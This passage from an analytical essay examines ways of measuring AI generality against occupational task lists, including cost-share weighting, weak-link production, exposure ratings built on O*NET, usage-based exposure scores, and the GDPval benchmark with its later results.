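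By this measure, a few tasks take up much of the working time in most jobs. The biggest task takes about 12% on average, the top three take 31%, and the top five take 46%. The median job in Bouquet and Sheffi's data has 19 tasks, and if each took equal time, any three would take only 16%. Working time and wages are also concentrated in a few tasks across the economy. Bouquet and Sheffi combined their time shares with employment and pay data for 8,491 tasks. The top 85 tasks, or 1%, account for 18.3% of working time when ranked by time and 22.6% of wages when ranked by wages. The top 425, or 5%, account for 51.2% of wages.

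If wages measure value, a system that outperformed people at those 425 tasks but failed the other 95% of the list could therefore satisfy OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work". An unweighted count would give the same system a score of 5%.

These estimates assume that every occurrence of every task in a job takes the same time. A five-minute task done every workday therefore counts two and a half times as much as a four-hour task done twice a week. Bouquet and Sheffi tested this assumption by giving more weight to non-routine tasks, which probably take longer. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones when they doubled the weight, but only 56% when they multiplied it by five.

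The assumption also brings back the splitting problem. If a job has two daily tasks, each is assigned half the working time. If O\*NET's analysts split one of them into three daily tasks, that work gets three quarters of the time, although the job hasn't changed. Unlike true cost shares, these estimates depend on how finely the list divides the work, and so does the finding that a few tasks dominate. Measuring the time directly would solve this. Bouquet and Sheffi suggest calibrating their figures with time-use data such as the American Time Use Survey, but that survey mostly records paid work as a single activity.

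Using wages to value tasks adds another approximation. Bouquet and Sheffi divide each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to time, so an hour that a surgeon spends filling in forms costs as much as an hour of surgery. The hospital does pay the surgeon the same for both hours, but it could hire someone much cheaper to fill in the forms.

O\*NET's importance ratings are not a good substitute for the share of time workers spend on each task. Occupations that concentrate on fewer tasks pay about 6% more for each standard deviation of concentration when tasks are weighted by time share, but about 4% less when they are weighted by importance. Bouquet and Sheffi take this as a sign that importance ratings show which tasks matter to a job, not how much of its labour each task uses.

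### When cost shares mislead

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity production, which each had sales of about 4% of US GDP. By the theorem, losing the same share of either should do equal damage. But shoppers can go to another store if half of Walmart's stores close, whereas little else in the economy works without electricity.

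Oil shows how much this can matter. According to Baqaee, oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, because the price rose sharply when supplies fell and buyers had few alternatives. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s cut world output by 0.61%, while a calculation that ignored the rising share would have put the loss at 0.23%.

For large improvements, fixed weights can overstate the gain. Suppose drafting, which makes up 30% of the office's costs, becomes ten times as productive. If we apply Hulten's formula with the share fixed at 30%, the office's output doubles ($10^{0.3} \approx 2$). But if every client needs fixed amounts of drafting and meeting time, the cost per client falls only from 100 to 73, and the office can serve 37% more clients. Even free drafting would allow only 43% more. The simpler sum of cost shares times savings gives the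 exact cost reduction in this case, since 30% times 90% is 27%.

How easily one thing can replace another also depends on the level of detail. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries are mostly complements, while firms within an industry are mostly substitutes. Tasks, by contrast, can become harder to substitute as they are divided more finely. A family can eat at a restaurant instead of cooking at home, but a cook can't make up for raw potatoes by chopping more onions. Demirer and colleagues call fixed proportions natural for modelling a specific production process in detail. So an economist who treats drafting as one task may assume that good research makes up for poor checking, when the client needs both.

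Economists call production of this kind a weak-link process, because the worst part limits the whole. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the formal version to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that led to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the quality of the product depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together. If a system does each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole job right only about 60% of the time. With a pass mark of 90%, it would pass all ten tasks if the list counted each step separately, but fail if the list counted the whole job as one task. Weighting the tasks differently can't fix this, because the difference comes from how errors combine.

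Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied the O-ring model to automation. In their version, a worker whose tasks are partly automated spends more time on the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains from automating another, and firms may automate several at once or none. They argue that adding up task-by-task scores, as most exposure indices do, overstates how much work people will lose.

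Weak links also mean that automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. Suppose production needs fixed amounts of every task, and AI does a share $G$ of the work by cost for free. Each unit of output then needs only $1-G$ as much labour, so the same workforce can produce $1/(1-G)$ times as much. Output doubles when AI covers 50% of the work and increases tenfold at 90%. Raising AI's share from 0% to 1% adds about 1% to output, while raising it from 98% to 99% doubles output. A measure of generality that gives each percentage point equal credit would count these two gains equally.

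Jones and Tonetti's history of American automation suggests that the range of automated tasks matters a great deal. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, TFP growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower. The tasks that machines don't do soon limit the gains from improving at the ones they do. The estimate is preliminary and depends on the list they got from ChatGPT, but it is a reason to care about how many tasks an AI system can do as well as how well it does a few.

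The order of the steps also affects how much a firm uses AI. Demirer and colleagues describe four steps, two of which AI does badly. Taking minutes as the unit, a person can do each of the other two in 8 minutes. AI succeeds at each of these 70% of the time, and a worker needs 6 minutes to instruct it and check each attempt. Each success therefore takes 8.6 minutes on average, so the firm leaves the step to a person. If the easier steps alternate with the harder ones, the firm uses no AI. But if the two easier steps are next to each other, AI can do both before anyone checks. It then succeeds 49% of the time, so both steps together take about 12 minutes on average instead of 16. The firm hands half of its steps to AI, although the steps, the workers and the AI are the same.

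Demirer and colleagues found signs that, among real workflows with the same share of steps that AI could speed up, those whose suitable steps were more scattered used AI for fewer steps. Two jobs with identical task lists and cost shares can therefore use the same system to different extents, and figures for how much work AI does partly reflect how firms arrange their work. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues relied on practitioners' descriptions of business processes and on task orders that a language model proposed for O\*NET's occupations.

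### Objections to economic weights

Weighting by cost can make a narrow tool look general. In Bouquet and Sheffi's data, each of the 85 costliest tasks accounts for 0.27% of wages on average, as much as 29 typical tasks from the rest of the list. A program that did only one of these tasks would outscore a system that could do 28 ordinary ones. Cost shares therefore can't measure variety by themselves. Suppose one system does a single task that accounts for 10% of wages, and another does 100 unrelated tasks that account for 0.1% each. Both cover 10% of wages, but the effective number of tasks, weighted by cost share, is 1 for the first system and 100 for the second. Reporting both the share of wages and the effective number of tasks would show how much work each system can do and how varied that work is.

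Weighting tasks by wages gives no weight to unpaid work. Raising one's own children has a cost share of zero, while the same work by a nanny counts. Statisticians often value housework at the wage of someone who does it for a living, and a measure of generality could do the same. Work whose value is much greater than its pay is harder to correct for. The United States employs only a few thousand mathematicians, so a system that could do all their work would gain almost nothing on a scale weighted by wages, however useful its theorems were.

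Dangerous abilities are a more serious omission. The pay data leave out criminal work, so the measure gives a system no credit for being able to rob a bank electronically. Some related work does count, because companies pay people to look for security flaws, but it is weighted by their salaries, not by the harm the same skill could do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links can slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks. A system must master nearly every task to transform the economy, but it may need only one to break something that everything else depends on. Jones's example is a system with superhuman programming skills that a criminal uses to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Cost shares measure what a task contributes when it goes well, so the risk of such attacks needs a separate measure.

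A task's cost share also falls once AI does it cheaply. If AI halves the cost of the office's drafting, drafting falls from 30% of total costs to about 18%. If AI cuts the cost by 99%, the share falls to 0.4%. The better AI gets at drafting, the less drafting counts in a measure based on current costs. Meanwhile, the tasks that AI can't do take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the growing weight of slowly improving industries reduced US productivity growth by 20 percentage points in total between 1948 and 2014.

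With current weights, what counts as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" would change as AI took over tasks. A system could take over task after task and still account for less than half of what employers spend, because the tasks it takes over become cheap. Adding up each task's share at the moment AI takes it over can give a total above 100%. If two tasks each account for half of spending and AI makes the first one free, the second rises to 100%, so the total is 150% once AI takes over both.

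The simplest solution is to use cost shares from a fixed year before AI had much effect, such as 2019, much as a price index can use a fixed basket of goods. The weights would then describe the economy that people ran without much help from AI, which is a reasonable standard for a system meant to match people. But a fixed year leaves out work that appears later, so the weights would need occasional updates that don't let AI's own success reduce them.

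How much these objections matter depends on what a definition is meant to measure. OpenAI's Charter refers to economic value, so its definition requires giving more weight to expensive tasks, and a plain count would be the wrong measure. Cost shares are also the natural choice for a government that wants to estimate the effect on wages and productivity. They fit the EU's phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" much less well, because a system that does many varied but badly paid tasks satisfies it as fully as one that does the same number of well-paid ones.

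Cost data can't show whether a system meets even the Charter's definition, which requires it to "outperform humans" at a task. Firms may give a task to a machine that does it worse than a person if the machine is cheap enough, or leave it to people when a machine would do it better but cost more. Payroll records show who does the work and what it costs, but to find out whether a system could do it better, someone has to judge the system's work or at least make an informed guess.

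## Exposure ratings and what they can show

Most research on AI and work relies on informed guesses. Researchers read a description of each task and rate whether AI could help with it, without testing a system on the task. They call a task exposed if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes, usually by at least half, without lowering the quality. Rating is far faster than testing. At a minute per task, one person could rate all 18,838 O\*NET task statements in about eight weeks of full-time work.

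### How *GPTs are GPTs* rated tasks

Many later studies use the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* or compare their own with them. Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, all but one of them at OpenAI, wrote the paper in 2023. Their rubric sorts tasks into four classes:

- E0, no exposure: a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT could at least halve the time on its own.
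- E2, exposure with software: the chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it might.
- E3, exposure with images: the same saving is possible, but only if the system can also handle images.

The raters labelled E3 separately to make their job easier, and the researchers then merged it with E2. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. The researchers call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary, but they chose it because raters could easily interpret it. In their own checks, it corresponded closely to whether AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it.

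The researchers reported three totals, which give no credit, half credit or full credit to tasks that need extra software (E2 and E3). If a job has ten tasks, two rated E1 and four rated E2, its exposure is 20%, 40% or 60%. The researchers preferred half credit because building the software takes further investment, but the choice of exactly half is a convention.

People rated all of O\*NET's detailed work activities and some of its task statements. The researchers rated the clearly physical activities, and contractors who had previously reviewed the output of OpenAI's models rated most of the rest. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, rated all 19,265 task statements. The human raters mostly didn't know which occupations an activity belonged to. This caused some odd results for activities like "Execute sales or other financial transactions," which covers both a casino cashier who hands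 over money at a counter and an online merchant who emails a confirmation.

People and GPT-4 gave the same answer about direct exposure for 80.8% of tasks. Much of that agreement could be chance, because each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and two raters who each picked 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22, but it rose to 0.65 when E2 counted in full. So people and GPT-4 agreed much better on whether AI could ever halve the time a task takes than on whether a chatbot alone could.

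The researchers acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but not most of the occupations. They also say that the analysis would be largely invalid if task lists did not represent how people work.

### The headline results

A language model alone could halve the time for about 15% of tasks, according to the human ratings. Adding software raises this to 47%, or 56% by GPT-4's ratings. In the paper's best-known results, which count tasks that need the added software as half exposed, around 80% of American workers are in occupations where at least 10% of tasks are exposed, and about 19% are in occupations where at least half are.

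The results for workers depend on a second threshold, the share of a job's tasks that must be exposed, and they are very sensitive to how much credit software gets. In the human ratings, 3% of workers are in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed when software gets no credit, and 49% when it gets full credit. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, gives 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs. The results also depend on how tasks are weighted. Barbers come out as fairly exposed if every task counts equally, presumably because booking appointments and keeping accounts then count as much as cutting hair.

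These figures are raters' judgments, not test results, and the chatbot the raters had to imagine is long out of date. It could take in only 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about recent events. A task it could not have helped with in 2023 may be easy for a current model.

### Measuring what people use AI for

Usage data replace the rater's guess about what AI could do with evidence of what people ask it to do. Tomlinson and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who sorted chatbot conversations into O\*NET's intermediate activities, combined several measures into a score for each occupation:

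$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005] \; c_j \, s_j \, w_{ij}.$$

The bracket equals 1 if activity $j$ reaches their threshold of 0.05% of use and 0 otherwise. The other terms are the share of the activity's conversations in which the chatbot completed the user's task ($c_j$), the share in which it showed it could do at least a moderate part of the activity ($s_j$), and the activity's weight in occupation $i$ ($w_{ij}$). For example, an activity that meets the threshold and makes up 20% of a job, with $c_j$ at 80% and $s_j$ at 50%, adds 0.08 to that job's score.

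The researchers calculated one score for what users wanted and another for what the chatbot did, because the two often differ. For example, a user may want to repair a machine, and the chatbot may teach them how. In 40% of conversations, the user's and chatbot's activities did not overlap at all. The average of the two scores had an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 with the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, so people's use of the chatbot broadly matched the earlier guesses.

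Success is harder to establish. A language model assessed whether each task was complete. In a later check on other conversations, its agreement with human judges was 0.29 in one comparison and 0.12 in another, on a scale where 0 is chance. The human judges' agreement with each other was only 0.25. A conversation alone often doesn't show whether the user's problem was solved.

Use also became more varied. In January 2024, 20 of the 332 activities accounted for three quarters of what users wanted, and by September it took 28. This count comes closer to measuring range than the exposure scores do, but it can rise either because the chatbot can do more or because people think of new uses for it.

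Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, used conversations with Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. They call their measure observed exposure. As Mouchel and colleagues write it out, the score for task $i$ is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{work uses}_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times m_i.$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the task's 2023 rating from *GPTs are GPTs*, which gives half credit to tasks that need additional software built on the model. The factor $m_i$ runs from 0.5, if people work through the task together with Claude, to 1, if they hand it over completely. A fully automated task scores 1 if Claude did it 100 times and 0 if Claude did it 99 times. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes.

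The formula makes observed exposure depend on the 2023 ratings, which were guesses that usage data might have corrected. A task rated E0 scores zero even if thousands of people now use Claude for it. This may not exclude much, since only 3% of Claude's use fell on such tasks. But the filter keeps the measure from counting success at tasks that people thought were out of reach, which would show a system becoming more general.

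Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match have a positive score, compared with about 55% that the 2023 ratings treat as at least partly exposed. The minimum of 100 uses is not especially strict, since it is about 0.0025% of the traffic and each O\*NET task would get about twice that if people used Claude equally for all of them. The low figure probably reflects uneven use of Claude more than limits on what it can do. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills and sending prescriptions to pharmacies, which the 2023 ratings put in E1. They agree that a language model could speed this up, but they never saw Claude do it. Legal rules, missing software or a habit of using another product could each explain the gap.

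In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings cover 94% of tasks and observed exposure covers 33%. Programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. The least exposed 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have zero observed exposure.

About 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude, according to Anthropic's report on use in February 2026. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai that month, down from 24% in November 2025. In an earlier report, Anthropic also weighted tasks by how often Claude succeeded, and found that Claude was less likely to succeed at tasks that would take a person longer.

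The company's June report, Anthropic (2026), added a survey in which about 9,700 Claude users said how much of their work AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than observed exposure for their occupations and lower than the 2023 ratings. More than a third expected that AI could do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents are unusually heavy users, and about 30% work in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. But they know the work they are rating, which the raters for *GPTs are GPTs* mostly didn't.

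### How much credit for software that nobody has built

Mouchel and colleagues examined how much exposure figures depend on how they are produced. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET. They updated the rubric to describe a current AI agent that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts, but has no custom software or access to a company's internal systems.

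They gave the models context for only half of the ratings. This context consisted of up to five relevant passages from news and research, six facts about the occupation's working conditions, and an instruction to split the task into parts and rate it by the part that takes most of the time. They combined the seven models' ratings both as a simple average and with weights chosen to match Anthropic's observed exposure as closely as possible.

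The table shows the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5 under each combination. The 2023 ratings give 36.2 million.

| | Simple average | Weights fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| With context | 39.0 | 30.1 |

Context lowers the total because the ratings then account for what slows a job down in practice. The fitted weights also lower it. About 92% of the tasks in Anthropic's data score zero, so the fit gives more weight to models with lower ratings. Qwen3 got more than half of the weight, and two of the seven models got none.

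The credit given to E2 and E3 matters even more. The next table gives the same count of workers, in millions, for different amounts of credit. Both columns from the new study use context.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 ratings | New ratings, simple average | New ratings, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| One quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
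| Three quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The new ratings find more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings if software that doesn't exist yet gets no credit, and far fewer if it gets full credit. The 2023 ratings put 41.4% of tasks in the classes that need software or images, while the new models, when given context, put 12% to 24% there. Most of the new models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did. Whether exposure seems to have risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on how much credit goes to software that doesn't exist yet, and Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle this.

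They are right that data can't settle how much credit to give for software that doesn't exist yet, but the purpose of the rating can. A government planning retraining over ten years has good reason to give credit for software that companies will probably build. Someone who wants to know how general a particular system is should give none, because a system can't do a task with a program that nobody has written. Once the program exists, the model and the program together are a different system, which a tester can assess separately. The first row of the table is therefore the relevant one for measuring generality.

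Among tasks rated feasible in 2023, the new ratings predict which ones people use Claude for better than the old ratings do. Given one task that people use Claude for and one that they don't, the old ratings rank the used task higher 54% of the time and the new ratings 64% to 67% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. But the version with context and fitted weights puts 304 of 1,288 tasks with observed use, almost a quarter, in E0. Most of these tasks include some drafting but are slow for other reasons, so people use AI for part of the task without halving the total time. Mouchel and colleagues also had no outside experts check the labels, and they used fairly small models to estimate what larger models can do.

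### Producing work and judging it

Exposure ratings treat a task as one thing that AI either speeds up or doesn't. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) splits a task into execution, which is producing a first version such as a draft report or a calculation, and evaluation, which is judging whether that version is correct and fit for use. An AI model scored all 19,265 task statements for how much of the task is execution and, separately, for whether AI can do the task.

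Four people who couldn't see the model's scores rated a random sample of 200 tasks. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the people's scores and 0.92 with scores from other AI models. The model's score also predicted the average of any three of the people better than the fourth person's score did. This is good agreement, but the people disagreed so much among themselves that Gan doubts a single correct score exists for each task. A score near the middle of the range will usually predict the average better than an individual with strong opinions does, whether or not the middle is right. The AI models may agree more closely with each other because they learned from similar text.

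Gan aims to explain changes in employment, with modest results. White-collar occupations with more execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, and this did not change after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so AI is probably not the whole cause. The distinction between execution and checking is more useful for interpreting exposure. Suppose a report takes six hours to draft and two hours to check. If AI drafts it in minutes and a person then spends three hours checking it, the total time falls from eight hours to about three, so the task counts as exposed. This doesn't show that the AI can tell a good report from a bad one. A system that can only draft would get the same rating for this task as one that can draft and check.

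### A transcription tool in hundreds of occupations

A transcription tool only turns recorded speech into text. Doctors dictate notes, journalists record interviews, police officers take statements, and secretaries write minutes of meetings. Wherever typing up speech takes most of the time, the tool could halve the total, so the task is exposed. Suppose this is true of 300 task statements in 200 occupations. That is thirty times the threshold of ten tasks that Moës proposed for the EU's definition of general-purpose AI. But the tool can't summarise an interview it has transcribed or answer a question about it. The European Commission's guidelines use a model that only transcribes speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose.

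The count is misleading because a whole task is rated as exposed even when the tool does only part of it. Suppose a journalist needs ten hours to produce an article and spends six of them transcribing interviews. If the tool cuts those six hours to one, the total falls to five and writing the article becomes an exposed task, even though the tool can't interview anyone or write. The 300 exposed tasks are different, but the tool does the same thing in each.

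Adjusting for overlap doesn't reliably fix this. The effective number of 300 equally weighted tasks with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair is about 1.1, which is right for the transcription tool. But a program that compared the wording of the task statements would find little in common between recording a patient's symptoms and reporting on a council meeting. If every pair had a similarity of 0.1, the effective number would be almost 10. To get the right answer, we would have to compare what the tool contributes to each task, which the task statements don't describe.

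Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if it spreads through the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. *GPTs are GPTs* takes its title from the claim that language models are such a technology. A technology can be general in the sense of having many uses without being able to do many things. The steam engine, one of the paper's examples, pumped water from mines, drove looms and pulled trains, but it only turns heat into motion.

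An AI system can also be able to do a task that doesn't count as exposed. If a task takes a person five minutes and explaining it to the AI takes four, the task isn't exposed, however well the AI does it. The raters for *GPTs are GPTs* had trouble with tasks such as making reservations, which older software already did. Exposure compares AI with how people work now, so the same system would expose more tasks in an office without that software.

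An occupation's exposure rating can fall even as AI models become more capable. Court reporters were rated 0.96 in 2023 but 0.21 in the index by Mouchel and colleagues, which uses context and fitted weights, although AI models improved greatly between the two. Their rating fell because the newer method gives more weight to the demands of working in real time in a courtroom. Between the same two sets of ratings, general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

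The problem is worse when the ratings cover a whole class of machines. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Together, robots and language models reach about 80% of tasks by working time. No single robot comes near this. The class includes driverless vehicles as well as machines that move goods around warehouses, and a driverless lorry can't pack a box. A class of narrow machines can cover almost all work even if none of them is general, just as ten narrow programs behind one menu can pass a ten-task test.

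Giving credit for E2 tasks raises a similar difficulty, since they would need many separate pieces of software, though every piece would use a language model. *GPTs are GPTs* contrasts tools that do one job, such as transcribing speech, with language models as "versatile building blocks" for other tools. If one model can power legal research software, a coding assistant and a customer service system, its usefulness in all three is some evidence that the model itself is general. It is weaker evidence than direct use, because the developers of each product supply part of the ability.

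### When exposure does say something about generality

A defender of exposure ratings could object that nobody rates transcription tools this way. The studies rate language models, which already do many different things, and for them exposure shows how widely a general ability applies. We know from experience that a language model can draft, summarise, translate and answer questions, but not how much of people's work consists of such things. The ratings suggest that a great deal of it does, even in occupations such as nursing and farming that few people associate with office software. It would be strange to ignore this when comparing systems of the same kind. If one model's language abilities help with contracts and another's also help with laboratory notes and engineering specifications, the second has the wider range.

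This is a good defence, but it assumes the generality that the count was supposed to measure. We must already know that the model's abilities are varied, and the ratings then show how widely those abilities apply. A transcription tool would also gain exposed tasks if it got better at handling strong accents and noisy rooms, though it would still only transcribe. So even among systems of one kind, a rising count can mean that a system has gained new abilities or become more reliable at an old one.

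One way to tell whether a new model is more general or only better at one kind of work is to look at which tasks become exposed. Raters could use one rubric for two successive models, count only what each can do without further software, and record whether the gains are in execution or evaluation and which of O\*NET's 41 generalized activities they belong to. A new model that adds 500 exposed tasks has probably become better at drafting if they all involve drafting documents, and more general if they include checking calculations, planning schedules and diagnosing equipment faults. Researchers would still have to test the model on a sample of those tasks to find out whether the raters were right.

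## Testing systems on a sample of occupational tasks

The surest way to find out whether a system can do a task is to give it the task. Nobody can do that for every task in O\*NET, but testers can use a sample, as pollsters do with voters. If they choose a few hundred tasks well, the share that a system passes is a good estimate of the share it would pass on the whole list. The accuracy of the estimate depends on where the tasks come from, how closely they resemble real work, and what the testers accept as a pass.

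### How OpenAI built GDPval

The best-known test of this kind is *GDPval*, which OpenAI published in September 2025. Its researchers began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP, including manufacturing, government and health care. In each sector they took up to five occupations with the largest total wages, provided that people do the work mostly at a computer. They had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, and kept the occupation if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by O\*NET's ratings, were digital.

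OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists the 44 occupations that qualified. They include lawyers, software developers and accountants, as well as registered nurses, concierges and supervisors of police and detectives. Teachers are missing, presumably because education is not one of the nine sectors. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, out of more than $10 trillion in American wages. If wages measure value, a system that did all of their work would still fall well short of doing "most economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's Charter.

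Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a product that the expert made, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. The median published task takes an expert five hours, and the longest takes 100.

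To grade a system, people who work in the task's occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabelled products. The system's score is the share of comparisons in which its product beats or ties with the human expert's. For each model in the main results, the researchers collected three attempts at every public task and had three people grade each attempt. This made 1,980 comparisons per model, which took more than an hour each on average, or about a year of one person's full-time work in total. The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a machine. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

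### How much of O\*NET the tasks reach

GDPval's coverage depends heavily on the list that researchers compare it with. The next table combines GDPval's own figures with figures from two later studies. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tests of AI agents to O\*NET. *Agents' Last Exam*, the benchmark of computer-based professional work, divides such work into 55 fields.

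| List | Entries that GDPval reaches | Coverage | Who matched them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All O\*NET task statements | 208 of about 19,000 | 1.1% | *GDPval* |
| O\*NET tasks in scope | 208 of 1,470 | 14.15% | *GDPval* |
| Fields of computer-based work | 16 of 55 | 29% | *Agents' Last Exam* |
| O\*NET job families | 11 of 23 | 47.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Generalized work activities | 24 of 41 | 58.5% | Wang and colleagues |
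| Generalized work activities | 26 of 41 | 63.4% | *GDPval* |
| O\*NET skills | 25 of 35 | 71.4% | *GDPval* |

Broad entries are easier to cover than narrow ones, so coverage mostly rises as the list gets shorter. But the two rows for generalized activities differ by two, even though they use the same 220 tasks and the same 41 entries. Wang and colleagues had a language model do the matching and checked 90 examples by hand. Agreement between the model and two people was about 90%, which is good but could still allow a difference of this size.

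Most GDPval tasks match several O\*NET tasks, because a GDPval task ends with a product that somebody could hand to a client or manager, while an O\*NET task statement usually describes one activity that goes into such products. OpenAI also encouraged larger tasks by having a model flag requests that looked like they would take five minutes.

The matches must also repeat often. If each of the 220 tasks matched only two statements, there would be 440 matches, so each of the 208 statements would come up about twice on average, while 1,262 never came up. Failures are also hard to interpret. If a financial report matches statements about collecting data, analysing them and advising clients, a tester can't tell from a bad report which of these the system can't do. A good report is better evidence, but it covers only one example of each.

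Other studies report coverage that sounds far more complete. *GDPval* covers 14% of the tasks in its occupations, while the test tasks in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) cover between 70.1% and 95.2% of employment for each of several skills. That study started with the same 2,131 computer-based O\*NET tasks as Shao and colleagues, identified the skills they require, and wrote a few tasks for each skill. An occupation counts as covered if the test includes a task that uses the skill in a similar way. This is a reasonable way to choose tasks on a small budget, but it assumes that a system that can analyse data in one occupation can do so in the others.

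Matching whole benchmarks to O\*NET can overstate coverage even more. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that 452 public benchmarks cover 24 of the 41 generalized activities and that the 17 missing ones are physical or managerial. It counts "Assisting and Caring for Others" as covered by 21 benchmarks. Nine of them are versions of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and another is WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Neither is much use for judging whether a system could care for a patient.

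Wang and colleagues found that 43 agent benchmarks reach 35 of the 41 activities. This is more than the 452 reach, partly because the model could assign several activities to each test question, and partly because the wording of many O\*NET activities leaves it unclear whether the work is physical. More usefully, they found that the tests are spread unevenly over the 35. Programming and mathematics dominate, so an average score across all these tests would mostly measure how well a system programs. Computer and mathematical jobs employ only 7.6% of American workers. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the test questions concern it. For legal work the figures are 70% and 0.3%.

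### From 47.6% to 84.9%

The best model in the first GDPval results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. GPT-5 scored 39%, and GPT-4o, released a year earlier, scored 12.5%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Aman Arora's review of *GDPval*. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had set a record. SuanNi's *Why GPT‑5.5 Beats Opus 4.7 and Sets a New Global SOTA* gives that score as 84.9%.

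That seems to be the latest published score against human experts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of its next model, used a variant called GDPval-AA, which rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. Claude Fable 5 came first with 1,760, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. On the usual version of the scale, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means graders would prefer its work about four times out of five. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cited *Agents' Last Exam* among its results, but EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval score for the model.

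An Elo rating can keep rising after models overtake the human experts. But it has no pass mark, so we can't convert it into a count of the tasks a model can do well. A model rated 1,760 usually beats one rated 1,600, but both might do nearly every task well or most of them badly.

A model's score can also rise without the model being able to do a wider range of tasks. OpenAI said it trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could improve on GDPval, and the model's score rose. Telling GPT-5 to check its work for formatting errors raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Before that, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Clients care about formatting, so it's fair to reward, but a model that stops producing black squares has not learned to do a new kind of work. The 220 tasks are public, so any developer can now train models on them.

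GDPval scores seem somewhat related to what people use AI for. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that use of its best models grew faster in company departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the link could be strong or absent.

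### Drawing the sample from somewhere else

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, decided that O\*NET suited long-term jobs better than freelance work. They started instead with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where people hire freelancers. They removed 21 categories that their method couldn't handle, advertised for freelancers in the other 43, and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The final test has 240 projects in 23 categories, including a good deal of design and of audio and video production. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

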